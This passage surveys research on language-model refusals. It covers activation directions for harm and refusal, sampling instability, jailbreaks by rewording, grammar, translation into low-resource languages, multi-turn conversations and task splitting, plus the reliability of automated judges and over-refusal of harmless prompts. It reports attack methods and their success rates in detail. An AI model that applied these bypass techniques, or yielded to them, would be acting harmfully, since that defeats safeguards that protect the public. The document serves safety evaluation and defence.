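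To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless request, asking the model whether the request could cause harm. Steering the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although it made the model refuse the same request when the question was absent. Conversely, *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that after researchers removed the components that carry out refusal, even a very large increase in the harm signal did not bring refusals back.

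Post-training seems to work mainly on the step from recognising harm to refusing. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models before and after this stage. A simple classifier could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the activations of the models that had not been through it, and post-training did not systematically make this easier. The researchers then measured how strongly an activation $h$ favours refusing:

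$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{w \in R} e^{z_w(h)} - \log \sum_{w \in C} e^{z_w(h)},$$

where $z_w(h)$ is the score for word $w$ as the next word, $R$ is a set of words typical of refusals and $C$ a set typical of helpful answers. Each layer of a model contains an attention part, which gathers information from other positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. In all 18 models, post-training increased how much more the MLPs raised this score for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of that effect before post-training and 64% afterwards.

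In the six models that can reason in writing before they answer, the classifier could still detect harm throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal came only where the answer began. Refusal therefore depends heavily on a late step at one point in the text, and some jailbreaks weaken that step while leaving the harm signal fairly strong. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that in three small open models, harmful requests in other languages could also produce too weak a signal along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

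### Chance and changed requests

A reworded request may get a different answer because the new wording moved it across the refusal boundary, because the answer changed by chance, or because the new version asks for something else, as when Jordan turned requests for usable instructions into requests for explanations. Researchers can estimate the effect of chance by sending the same text repeatedly. They need people or other models to compare the two requests and judge whether the content has changed.

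Chance comes in because a model gives every possible next word a score $z_i$ and then draws one with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how randomly the model draws each word. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, and at a temperature of 1 the refusal has a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the word with the highest score. Since the push towards refusal is concentrated at the start of the answer, a single unlucky draw there can change the whole reply.

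In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each prompt 20 times, using five seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. The average was 24.9%, or 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals. Changing only the seed changed the label for an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

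Some topics were much less stable than others. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label, and this applied to 89% of the prompts about copyrighted material but to none of the 15 about self-harm. This is unsurprising, since quoting a few lines of a song is often fine but quoting all of it may not be. Instability also means that a user can sometimes get an answer by repeating a request. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully, and for half of these the expected number of attempts before full compliance was two or fewer.

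Replies should not vary at a temperature of zero, but small differences in how graphics chips do their arithmetic can alter them. The judge adds some noise too. In 154 cases one model, Qwen 2.5, gave the same reply five times, and the judge still gave mixed labels in nine of them. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests five times each to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 at a temperature of zero. The text of the replies often varied, but the judgement of whether a reply was unsafe never did. They tested different models and used only two labels, which probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Because their judgements were so stable, chance explains almost none of the changes they found when they altered the wording of requests.

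### Harmful requests in other words

Zhou and colleagues prepared five versions of each of their 370 requests: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect phrasing. They wrote the versions in advance and sent the same ones to five models. A judge from a different company decided whether each reply contained harmful content that someone could use. They also reworded 250 harmless prompts from XSTest in the same way.

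| Model | Unsafe answer to the original | Unsafe answer to at least one of five versions | Harmless prompts refused only after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

No single version of the requests was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, only six showed a clear difference, and in five of those the new wording led to fewer unsafe answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered unsafely 14.3% of the time when given paraphrases and 14.9% when given the originals. Wording affected individual requests more than these averages suggest. Different requests failed in different versions, and 48 of the 370 got an unsafe answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro only after rewording. Across the five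 models, the share of such requests ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%.

Some of these changes could be of the third kind, where the new version asks for something else. The judge found that 92% of the paraphrases kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect versions did. When Zhou and colleagues left out the versions whose intent had changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. The same judge rated both the intent and the answers, so this check is helpful but not independent. All five models also date from 2025 or earlier.

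Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a much larger effect in a newer model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. Karne put each of 647 harmful requests into three versions that differed in how plainly they stated their aim. Two language models and two people checked that the aim had not changed. Karne sent each version eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the bluntest versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. The main results also held for a second model, Qwen3 32B.

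Softer wording can change a model's decision to refuse without making its answer safe. Karne tested whether indirect requests were simply milder ones that deserved an answer by grading the answers against the original request. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in the blunt version but answered in a softer one, 297 (86%) received at least one answer that two separate graders both rated harmful.

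This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose indirect versions reduced unsafe answers on three of five models. Part of the explanation is the starting point. The 28-fold increase, from 12 to 340, compares the bluntest versions with the softest. The model answered 60 of the requests in their original wording, so the increase from ordinary wording is less than sixfold. Karne also allowed eight attempts per version where Zhou and colleagues allowed one, and more of Zhou's indirect versions may have lost their original aim. The two studies also used different models. Nobody has yet run both sets of rewordings on the same models, which would show how much each difference contributes.

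Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in 2024 that a small grammatical change could be enough to get a refused request answered. Klerings and colleagues followed this up by varying only the grammar of 100 harmful requests. They put each request into eight grammatical forms, including the original command, and sent each version ten times to 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if any of the ten replies was harmful. Depending on the model, the most effective form succeeded 15 to 71 percentage points more often than the commands. Larger models were not reliably less affected, and in three of the eight model families the larger model had the wider gap.

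### Predicting a refusal

A model with a settled view of which requests to refuse might be able to report that view. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a new conversation. The test had 300 requests at five levels of harm, each with two paraphrases. The predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's main mistake was to predict refusals that did not happen.

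The two Claude models treated all three wordings alike for 87% to 89% of the requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. These figures slightly overstate the models' consistency, because 200 of the 300 requests were at the three mildest levels. Even at the third of those levels, the models almost never refused, so a paraphrase could change little. When a model treated the wordings differently, the accuracy of the predictions fell to between 56% and 79%.

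Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models are rarely undecided. The design can't support this conclusion, because with one reply to each of three wordings, a request's refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the range from 40% to 60% had to be nearly empty. Larsen's 20 replies per prompt are better evidence, and they include many cases in which a model refused the same prompt only some of the time.

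### Asking again after a refusal

People who have been refused often ask for less. Salespeople and fundraisers sometimes do this deliberately, opening with a request that is too large so that the real one looks modest. Psychologists call this technique door-in-the-face. Jordan tested it using the nine commercial models and 60 opinion questions described earlier. Jordan first asked for a full ranking of a class of institutions, presented as objective fact, and after the model refused, asked for a single opinion.

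Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the smaller requests without an earlier refusal and 65.8% after refusing a larger version of the same request. Three other Claude models also answered more often after the refusal, by 14 to 26 percentage points. The share fell on three models, from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 58.8% to 43.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 29.8% to 13.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The remaining two hardly changed. All nine models answered more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one, and on seven the difference was large enough to rule out chance.

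Jordan's second experiment suggests that this is not a general way around refusals. It used the larger group of sometimes-refused requests from which the rewritten ones came, most of which asked for something usable. None of the six models tested became significantly more willing to answer after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5 answered 13.3 percentage points less often. Jordan suggests that a model tends to keep to the position it took in its last reply. A model can refuse to declare a ranking objectively true and still consistently give an opinion, but refusing to write something harmful also rules out writing a smaller piece of it. This explanation fits the results, though Jordan inferred it from behaviour alone and did not use plainly harmful requests in either experiment.

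All nine models became less likely to answer an opinion question after answering a harmless factual question on the same topic at the start of the conversation. The response therefore depends on more than the text of the request, so a fair test of rewording has to keep the rest of the conversation the same.

### Pattern matching or noisy judgement

One interpretation of these experiments is that refusal is shallow pattern matching, where a model refuses requests that look like the ones it learned to refuse. Changing the form of a request would then get past the model because it had mostly learned the form. The other interpretation is that the model judges harm soundly and its answers vary with wording only in borderline cases.

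The two readings predict different kinds of change. Noise should push answers in both directions and cancel out on average. Zhou and colleagues found something close to this, with rewordings causing new refusals of harmless prompts about as often as new unsafe answers to harmful ones. If a model's answers to the different versions had been independent, between 26% and 58% of the harmful requests would have received at least one unsafe answer, depending on the model. The actual range was 12% to 28%, so how a model answers one version is strongly related to how it answers the others.

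Noise can't explain Karne's result, in which softer wording changed the outcome of hundreds of requests in one direction and almost none in the other. It can't explain the effect of grammar either. Klerings and colleagues found a component in a small model, Gemma 2 2B, that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every previously answered harmful request that was phrased in another grammatical form. Strengthening randomly chosen components made it refuse only 18% of these requests. The component has nothing to do with harm, so the model must have learned to treat the form of a command as one of the conditions for refusing.

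However, the model's refusals depended on the harm in a request as well as its form. Strengthening the same component made the model refuse 49% to 66% of harmless requests that looked risky, depending on their grammar, and weakening it in harmful commands produced a harmful answer only 8% of the time. A pure pattern matcher that responded to commands would have done much worse.

Researchers disagree about whether the harm signal survives rewording. Klerings and colleagues found that a classifier applied to the model's activations was equally accurate on all eight grammatical forms, and they conclude that recognition stays intact. But the classifier was right only about 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is weak evidence of a firm judgement. Karne measured the harm signal in Gemma 4 and found that it dropped as the wording softened. The signal was 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations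 above the average for harmless requests when the model refused, and 1.2 to 1.5 above it when the model answered.

Both findings can be true because a change of grammar leaves most of the incriminating words in place, whereas a softer request gives less evidence of what the person wants. Some loss of signal is therefore reasonable. It becomes a failure when the answer would be just as useful to someone with bad intentions, and in Karne's test the answer usually was.

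The best explanation is therefore that models have both a real but graded sensitivity to harm, which increases when a request is plainly worded, and a learned habit of refusing that is tied too closely to familiar forms of request. Gondil's predictions don't help to choose between these two readings, because a model sees the same wording, with the same misleading cues, when it predicts whether it will refuse as when it answers.

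If the habit comes from one-sided examples, more varied ones should weaken it. Klerings and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of safety examples, one written entirely as commands and one in a mixture of forms. With the mixed set, the success rate of harmful requests in the most vulnerable form fell from 85% to 8%, and general abilities hardly changed. But the rate for plain commands rose from zero to 23%. The mixed set contained fewer refused commands, while most of the other training data consisted of commands to obey.

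## Whether refusals survive translation

Developers have done most of their safety training in English, so translating a request can take it further from the training examples than changing only its grammar. In 2023, translation made models much less likely to refuse. It makes almost no difference on many newer models, and some refuse translated requests more often than the English originals.

### The gap in 2023

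In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 refused almost every harmful request in English but answered many of the same requests in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into twelve languages with Google Translate, then translated GPT-4's replies back into English. Human graders judged that GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, compared with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic.

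The study's headline figures are 79% for low-resource languages and under 15% for the rest, but they measure different things. The 79% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four languages: Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. The 15% is a ceiling for each better-resourced language on its own. Counted in the same way as the 79%, four mid-resource languages together reached 22% and four high-resource ones 11%, which is still a very large gap. If success in one low-resource language had been unrelated to success in the others, the four rates would have combined to

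$$1-(1-0.531)(1-0.431)(1-0.289)(1-0.160)\approx 0.84.$$

The actual figure, 79%, is close to this. Different requests got through in different languages, so testing one low-resource language would have missed many of the failures in the others.

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages to create MultiJail, now a standard test. They class a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and as high-resource if it makes up more than 1%. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, 3.6% in the other high-resource languages and 10.2% in the low-resource ones. The figures for ChatGPT were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%. Both models were about three times as likely to answer unsafely in a low-resource language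 as in a high-resource one other than English.

ChatGPT did worst in Bengali, where 28% of its answers were unsafe. Deng and colleagues point out that Bengali has 285 million native speakers, who could get such answers just by writing in their own language.

### The same test on newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, reran MultiJail on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 pairs of prompts and responses. In low-resource languages, 24.5% of the answers were unsafe, against 22.2% in high-resource languages. Both rates look much worse than GPT-4's in 2023, but only the gaps between languages are comparable, because the account of the rerun omits who or what judged the answers. The table gives each model's gap in percentage points, where a positive number means the model was less safe in low-resource languages.

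| Model | Low-resource minus high-resource |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

The first three models account for all of the average gap, because the other ten average slightly below zero. Two of the three are small, and Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, so the old pattern persists mainly in models that are cheap to run and anyone can download.

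Some details of the rerun are unreliable. The paper's text puts all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within one point of zero, but its list gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a gap of 2.8 points. The paper marks the gaps for Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3 as statistically significant, but not the far larger gap for Llama. It reports that the overall gap of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), yet that gap would be more than six standard errors from zero if every answer counted as a separate observation. The test probably used closer to one observation per translated prompt, which is defensible because a prompt that gets past one model often gets past others.

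The choice of languages is a more important limit. MultiJail's low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and Yong and colleagues had put Bengali in their middle group. The rerun therefore gives little information about Zulu or Scots Gaelic, where GPT-4 had done worst. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the safety gap between languages persists. It also found that African languages have fewer safety tests than those of other multilingual regions. Its evidence includes the 2023 results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so the conclusion that the gap persists is more convincing for small open models and rarely tested languages than for the leading commercial models.

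Some models are now less safe in English than in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models on MultiJail, each configuration being one model at one randomness setting. They sent every prompt ten times and collected 1.9 million responses. English was less safe in 22 configurations, made up of all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The reversal matters much less for DeepSeek, whose overall unsafe rate was only about 3%. OpenAI's models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

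A model that doesn't understand a request can't give a harmful answer to it, which might explain why Grok answered more safely outside English. Zhang and colleagues checked for this and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of cases. After they corrected for it, Grok's rate of unsafe answers was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in any of the low-resource languages.

A raw success rate does not show whether a failure comes from the model, the language or the particular request. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. They estimated the probability that configuration $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ as

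$$P = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The configuration has a general level of safety $\theta_j$, which $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts for the language. On the other side are the difficulty of the prompt in English, $\beta_i$, the added difficulty of the language as a whole, $\gamma_L$, and any further difficulty of this prompt in this language, $\tau_{iL}$. The factor $\alpha_i$ describes how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer configurations from less safe ones. Large values of $\tau$ were most common for requests about physical harms such as theft and weapons. Two models with the same average could therefore fail on quite different combinations of topic and language.

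### Refusals that appear only in Korean

Translated tests change the language of a request but not its setting, so a Korean version may still ask about an American agency. In the main ROK-FORTRESS experiment, Lee and colleagues varied language and setting separately. The fake restaurant review would have four versions under this design, in English or Korean and about a restaurant in Chicago or Busan. The actual tasks concerned national security and public safety. Translators prepared all four versions of 670 tasks, and two versions of another 565 that had no national setting.

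Each task came with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content in the answer. The risk score for an answer was

$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the harmful content is present and 0 if it is not, and the weight $w_i$ runs from 1 to 3 with the severity of the harm. A refusal scored zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, switching from English to Korean lowered the average score of the 14 models by about 10 points, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4.

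In 1,048 cases, a model complied with a request in English or Korean and refused it in the other language. Models answered in English and refused in Korean in 67.8% of these cases, and did the reverse in 32.1%. Testing only whether English refusals fail in Korean would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the cases. Changing the setting of a request also changed responses in both directions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer to a request about obtaining an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused when the city was Incheon, citing local law. Llama 4 Maverick refused a request about smuggling from Mexico to the United States but answered its counterpart about China and Korea.

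Part of the difference arose because the prompts contained jailbreak tactics that their writers had refined against American models in English, and some of these tactics worked less well once translated. Lee and colleagues therefore reduced every task to a plain request of one or two sentences. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 percentage points, while the five general-purpose open models complied more often, by 6.0 points, which is the pattern that researchers had found in 2023.

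The closed models' caution in Korean also affected harmless requests. Each harmful task had a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which the writers deliberately made borderline. Closed models refused 7.0% of these harmless tasks in English with an American setting, 11.3% in Korean with the same setting, and 14.7% in Korean with a Korean setting. The corresponding rates for open models were 4.6%, 5.9% and 7.9%. Closed models therefore mistakenly refused Korean requests set in Korea about twice as often as English requests set in America, though ordinary questions would draw fewer refusals than these borderline ones.

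Extra refusals don't explain the whole difference in risk. When Lee and colleagues left out the refusals and scored the remaining answers to harmful prompts, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful content in Korean.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, the reply alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the internals of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. They refused few harmless requests in either group.

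Aziz and colleagues computed an arrow $v$ from harmless to harmful requests, as Arditi and colleagues had done in English, but used all ten high-resource languages. The score of a new request $x$ is

$$s(x)=h(x)^{\top}v,$$

which measures how far its activation $h(x)$ lies along the arrow. In most of the 23 languages in the study, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. Even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above the 50% that guessing would give. Information about harm was therefore present in many cases where the model did not refuse.

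However, harmful requests had lower scores in low-resource languages. If a model refuses only requests that score above a certain threshold, it can fail to refuse a harmful request in Khmer even when that request scores higher than nearly every harmless one in Khmer. Similarly, a threshold for matching pictures can work well on one collection and badly on another.

If the weak signal causes the failures, strengthening it should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding a multiple of the arrow to the activations,

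$$h(x)\leftarrow h(x)+\lambda v,$$

and many of the refusals came back. The low-resource languages needed a larger $\lambda$ than the high-resource ones, as the lower scores would predict. Adding the arrow to every request would also cause refusals of harmless ones, so the researchers trained a simple classifier to decide when to add it and when to remove it. They calibrated the classifier for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. In the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

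The test supports the explanation but doesn't fully justify the paper's title, because a third of the harmful requests still got an answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the classifier had mistaken 94% of these requests for harmless, which suggests that recognition was still a problem. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of them, but adding the arrow still did not produce a refusal. Like the arrow of Arditi and colleagues, this one may contain part of the decision to refuse as well as the recognition of harm.

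Models seem to fail to recognize harm in some languages. Ifebi and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of three small models. The classifiers detected harm well in most of the 18 languages studied, but for Yoruba and Zulu they did little better than guessing in the models' later layers. Aziz and colleagues could detect harm in Yoruba, but in the middle layers. The signal may be present in the middle layers and fade before it can affect the answer, although the studies also used different prompts and classifiers.

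This evidence from small models helps explain the 17-point gap for Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies included. It can't show why the gap has nearly closed in Claude and GPT models, because outsiders can't inspect their activations. But Zhang and colleagues found that commercial models' answers varied more between attempts at the same prompt in low-resource languages, as one would expect if the push towards refusal were often only just strong enough.

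### Longer conversations

Translation alone now rarely gets a harmful request past a commercial model. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 MultiJail requests to seven models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were already fairly old. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%, in isiZulu. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

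Marx and Dunaiski contrast their low rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported in 2023 for ChatGPT in Swahili (Kiswahili). That comparison greatly exaggerates the improvement, because the 83.49% comes from a test that added a well-known jailbreak text to each request. Without that text, ChatGPT's average rate across the three low-resource languages was 14.9%, and its Swahili rate can't have been above about 16.5%.

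Longer conversations were much more effective. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations in which people had previously led a model to a harmful answer over several turns. In English, between 52.7% and 83.6% of them succeeded, depending on the model. The rates were 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili, and the averages for isiXhosa and isiZulu were below 50%. Attacks in English had an advantage because the original conversations had all succeeded in that language. Even so, long conversations weakened these models' refusals more than the change of language did.

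When native speakers corrected the translations and continued the conversations themselves, the average attack success rate across all the languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Better translation probably helped, but it's unclear how much, because the speakers could also adapt to each reply, unlike a replayed script, and they tested only three of the seven models. The rate also rose by 15 percentage points in English, where there was no translation to improve. Marx and Dunaiski nevertheless conclude that translation quality is the critical factor.

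### Errors in translation and grading

A bad translation can make a model look safer than it is, because a garbled request is hard to answer harmfully. In the replayed conversations, isiXhosa and isiZulu had the lowest rates of harmful answers but also more irrelevant or nonsensical ones. Yong and colleagues found the same problem in 2023, when about two-thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani were too unclear to classify. For example, GPT-4 misread a request for a computer script as being about a theatre script.

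Translation errors seem to matter less in a carefully prepared collection. Native speakers translated MultiJail, and a separate group checked samples of their work. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, the extra difficulty of a prompt in a given language. A few severe mistranslations still produced some of the most extreme values, so someone who reads the language needs to check a surprising result for a single prompt.

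Even perfectly translated requests test only for harms that somebody has already described in the original language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Inuwa-Dutse in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. A set of requests translated from English would be unlikely to include questions about those products.

The judge is another source of error. Lee and colleagues compared automated judges with people on 97 tasks using Cohen's kappa,

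$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.80 on the original English versions and 0.65 on the Korean translations. Of 14 judges, 13 did worse on the translations, including three of the four from Korean companies. Claude Opus 4.5 also refused to grade about a fifth of the answers, so a team that relied on it alone would have lost many of its results.

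ROK-FORTRESS reports less harm in Korean, but a judge that misses harmful content in Korean would produce the same result. Lee and colleagues therefore checked the result against human labels. People also found less harm in Korean for all five models in that check, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge. Its agreement with two human graders across ten languages had a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with an average of 0.96 in English alone. The graders relied on Google Translate for most of the other languages, so some of the disagreement could be due to their errors.

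### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes have run a multilingual test, partly to find out how far they can trust automated judges. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which Singapore led with institutes from Japan, Kenya, France and several other countries. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Native speakers checked the translations, and people reviewed the automated judge's verdicts.

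Both models were generally a little less safe outside English, with results in every language within about 10% to 15% of the English ones. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese also lagged, so the gap wasn't confined to low-resource languages. Of the five areas tested, protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations. These figures come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few human reviewers.

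The institutes concluded that automated judges still need human supervision, particularly when an answer is ambiguous. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid a direct no, which would be impolite. A judge that checks for the usual English form of a refusal could easily misclassify both kinds of reply.

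The report appeared in January 2026, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025. A further exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Part of it tested two models as agents in nine languages, on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, with two other models as judges (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). The institutes were again more interested in how to test than in the scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published joint exercise after that one, so no joint government test has yet covered the models of the past year.

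## Why splitting a task defeats request-by-request judgement

A paraphrase or translation still contains the whole aim of the original request, so a good enough model could recognise it. When the task is split up, no single request contains the whole aim. For example, a task might need three pieces of help that people often ask for individually for good reasons, and that do harm only in combination.

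Some invented numbers show how little a single request reveals. A service has a million users, of whom 20,000 ask for A for good reasons, 20,000 for B and 20,000 for C. Another 100 people want the harmful combination and ask for all three. The chance that someone asking for A is one of those 100 is

$$\frac{100}{20{,}000+100}\approx 0.5\%.$$

A better model can't improve on this figure if everyone words the request for A in the same way, because a rule applied to one request at a time has to treat them all alike. Refusing A turns away 200 honest people for each one it stops, while answering A and, by the same reasoning, B and C gives the 100 everything they need. Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 users who send the same message would favour answering each piece, unless the possible harm was extreme, because only about five would want the combination.

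The rule could block the task by refusing just one of the three pieces. If only 50 honest people ever asked for C, refusing C would turn away only those 50. But the person may be able to get C from another model or a library, or divide the task differently. A service that wants to prevent thousands of harmful tasks also has to refuse at least one piece of each, and together those refusals turn away many honest people.

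Computer security already shows this drawback, because attackers and defenders need much of the same help. *The story behind the intelligence*, a newsletter from Cisco's Talos security researchers, calls it the "safety penalty". It gives the example of a breach in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data.

The three requests together are much better evidence of bad intentions than any one of them. If honest users chose A, B and C independently, only $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02^3 = 8$ would ask for all three, and 100 of the 108 people who asked for all three would want the harmful combination. But real requests cluster. An owner working on a restaurant's website, for example, might make all three requests that could go into the fake restaurant review. If one in ten of the honest people who asked for A also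 asked for B and C, there would be 2,000 such people, and the share with bad intentions would fall below 5%. Clustering therefore makes bad intentions hard to identify even for monitors that link requests.

### Harm that builds up over several answers

The usual test for a jailbreak is whether the model produces a forbidden output. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) writes this test as a score of 1 if the model's answer belongs to a set of forbidden answers and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who splits a task can get what they want from answers that each score 0.

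Glukhov and colleagues propose measuring what the person learns. Let $q$ be the harmful question, which the person never sends, and let $A_q$ be the set of answers to it that would be dangerous to know. The person begins with a degree of belief $p(a \mid q)$ in each answer $a$. After $k$ exchanges with the model, recorded as $h_k$, the belief is $p(a \mid h_k, q)$. The harm is

$$S=\sum_{a\in A_q} p(a\mid h_k,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid h_k,q)}{p(a\mid q)}.$$

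The logarithm measures how many times stronger the belief has become. Multiplying by the final belief gives little weight to increases that still leave the person very unsure. With natural logarithms, going from 10% to 90% confidence in a dangerous answer scores $0.9 \times \ln 9 \approx 1.98$. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase but scores only 0.02. Becoming confident of a harmless answer does not count as harm.

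A defence of the kind they describe randomly alters or withholds some answers, so that the average value of $S$ stays below a limit $\varepsilon$ whichever question the person asks. The person can ask several questions in separate conversations, however, and a filter that sees only one of them can't adjust to the others. For $k$ such questions, Glukhov and colleagues prove that

$$\text{average leakage}\;\le\; k\varepsilon + D,$$

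where $D$ depends on how the answers are related to one another. If they are independent given what the person already believed, $D$ is zero and the limits simply add up. To keep the total over 100 questions within a fixed budget, the service can then spend only a hundredth of the budget on each answer.

Honest users also lose out. Glukhov and colleagues prove that an honest user can learn at most $\varepsilon$ plus two allowances from an answer. The first allowance is for the part of her question that the dangerous knowledge would not settle, and the second is for information that would lead an attacker towards harmless conclusions. A researcher who needs exactly the knowledge an attacker wants gets almost nothing from the first allowance, however good her reasons are.

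The guarantee also limits only the average amount of information leaked, so a single run could leak more. It covers a fixed number of questions, and someone who opens extra accounts can ask more. To apply it, a developer would have to list the dangerous answers and describe what attackers already believe, which nobody can do for a general chatbot.

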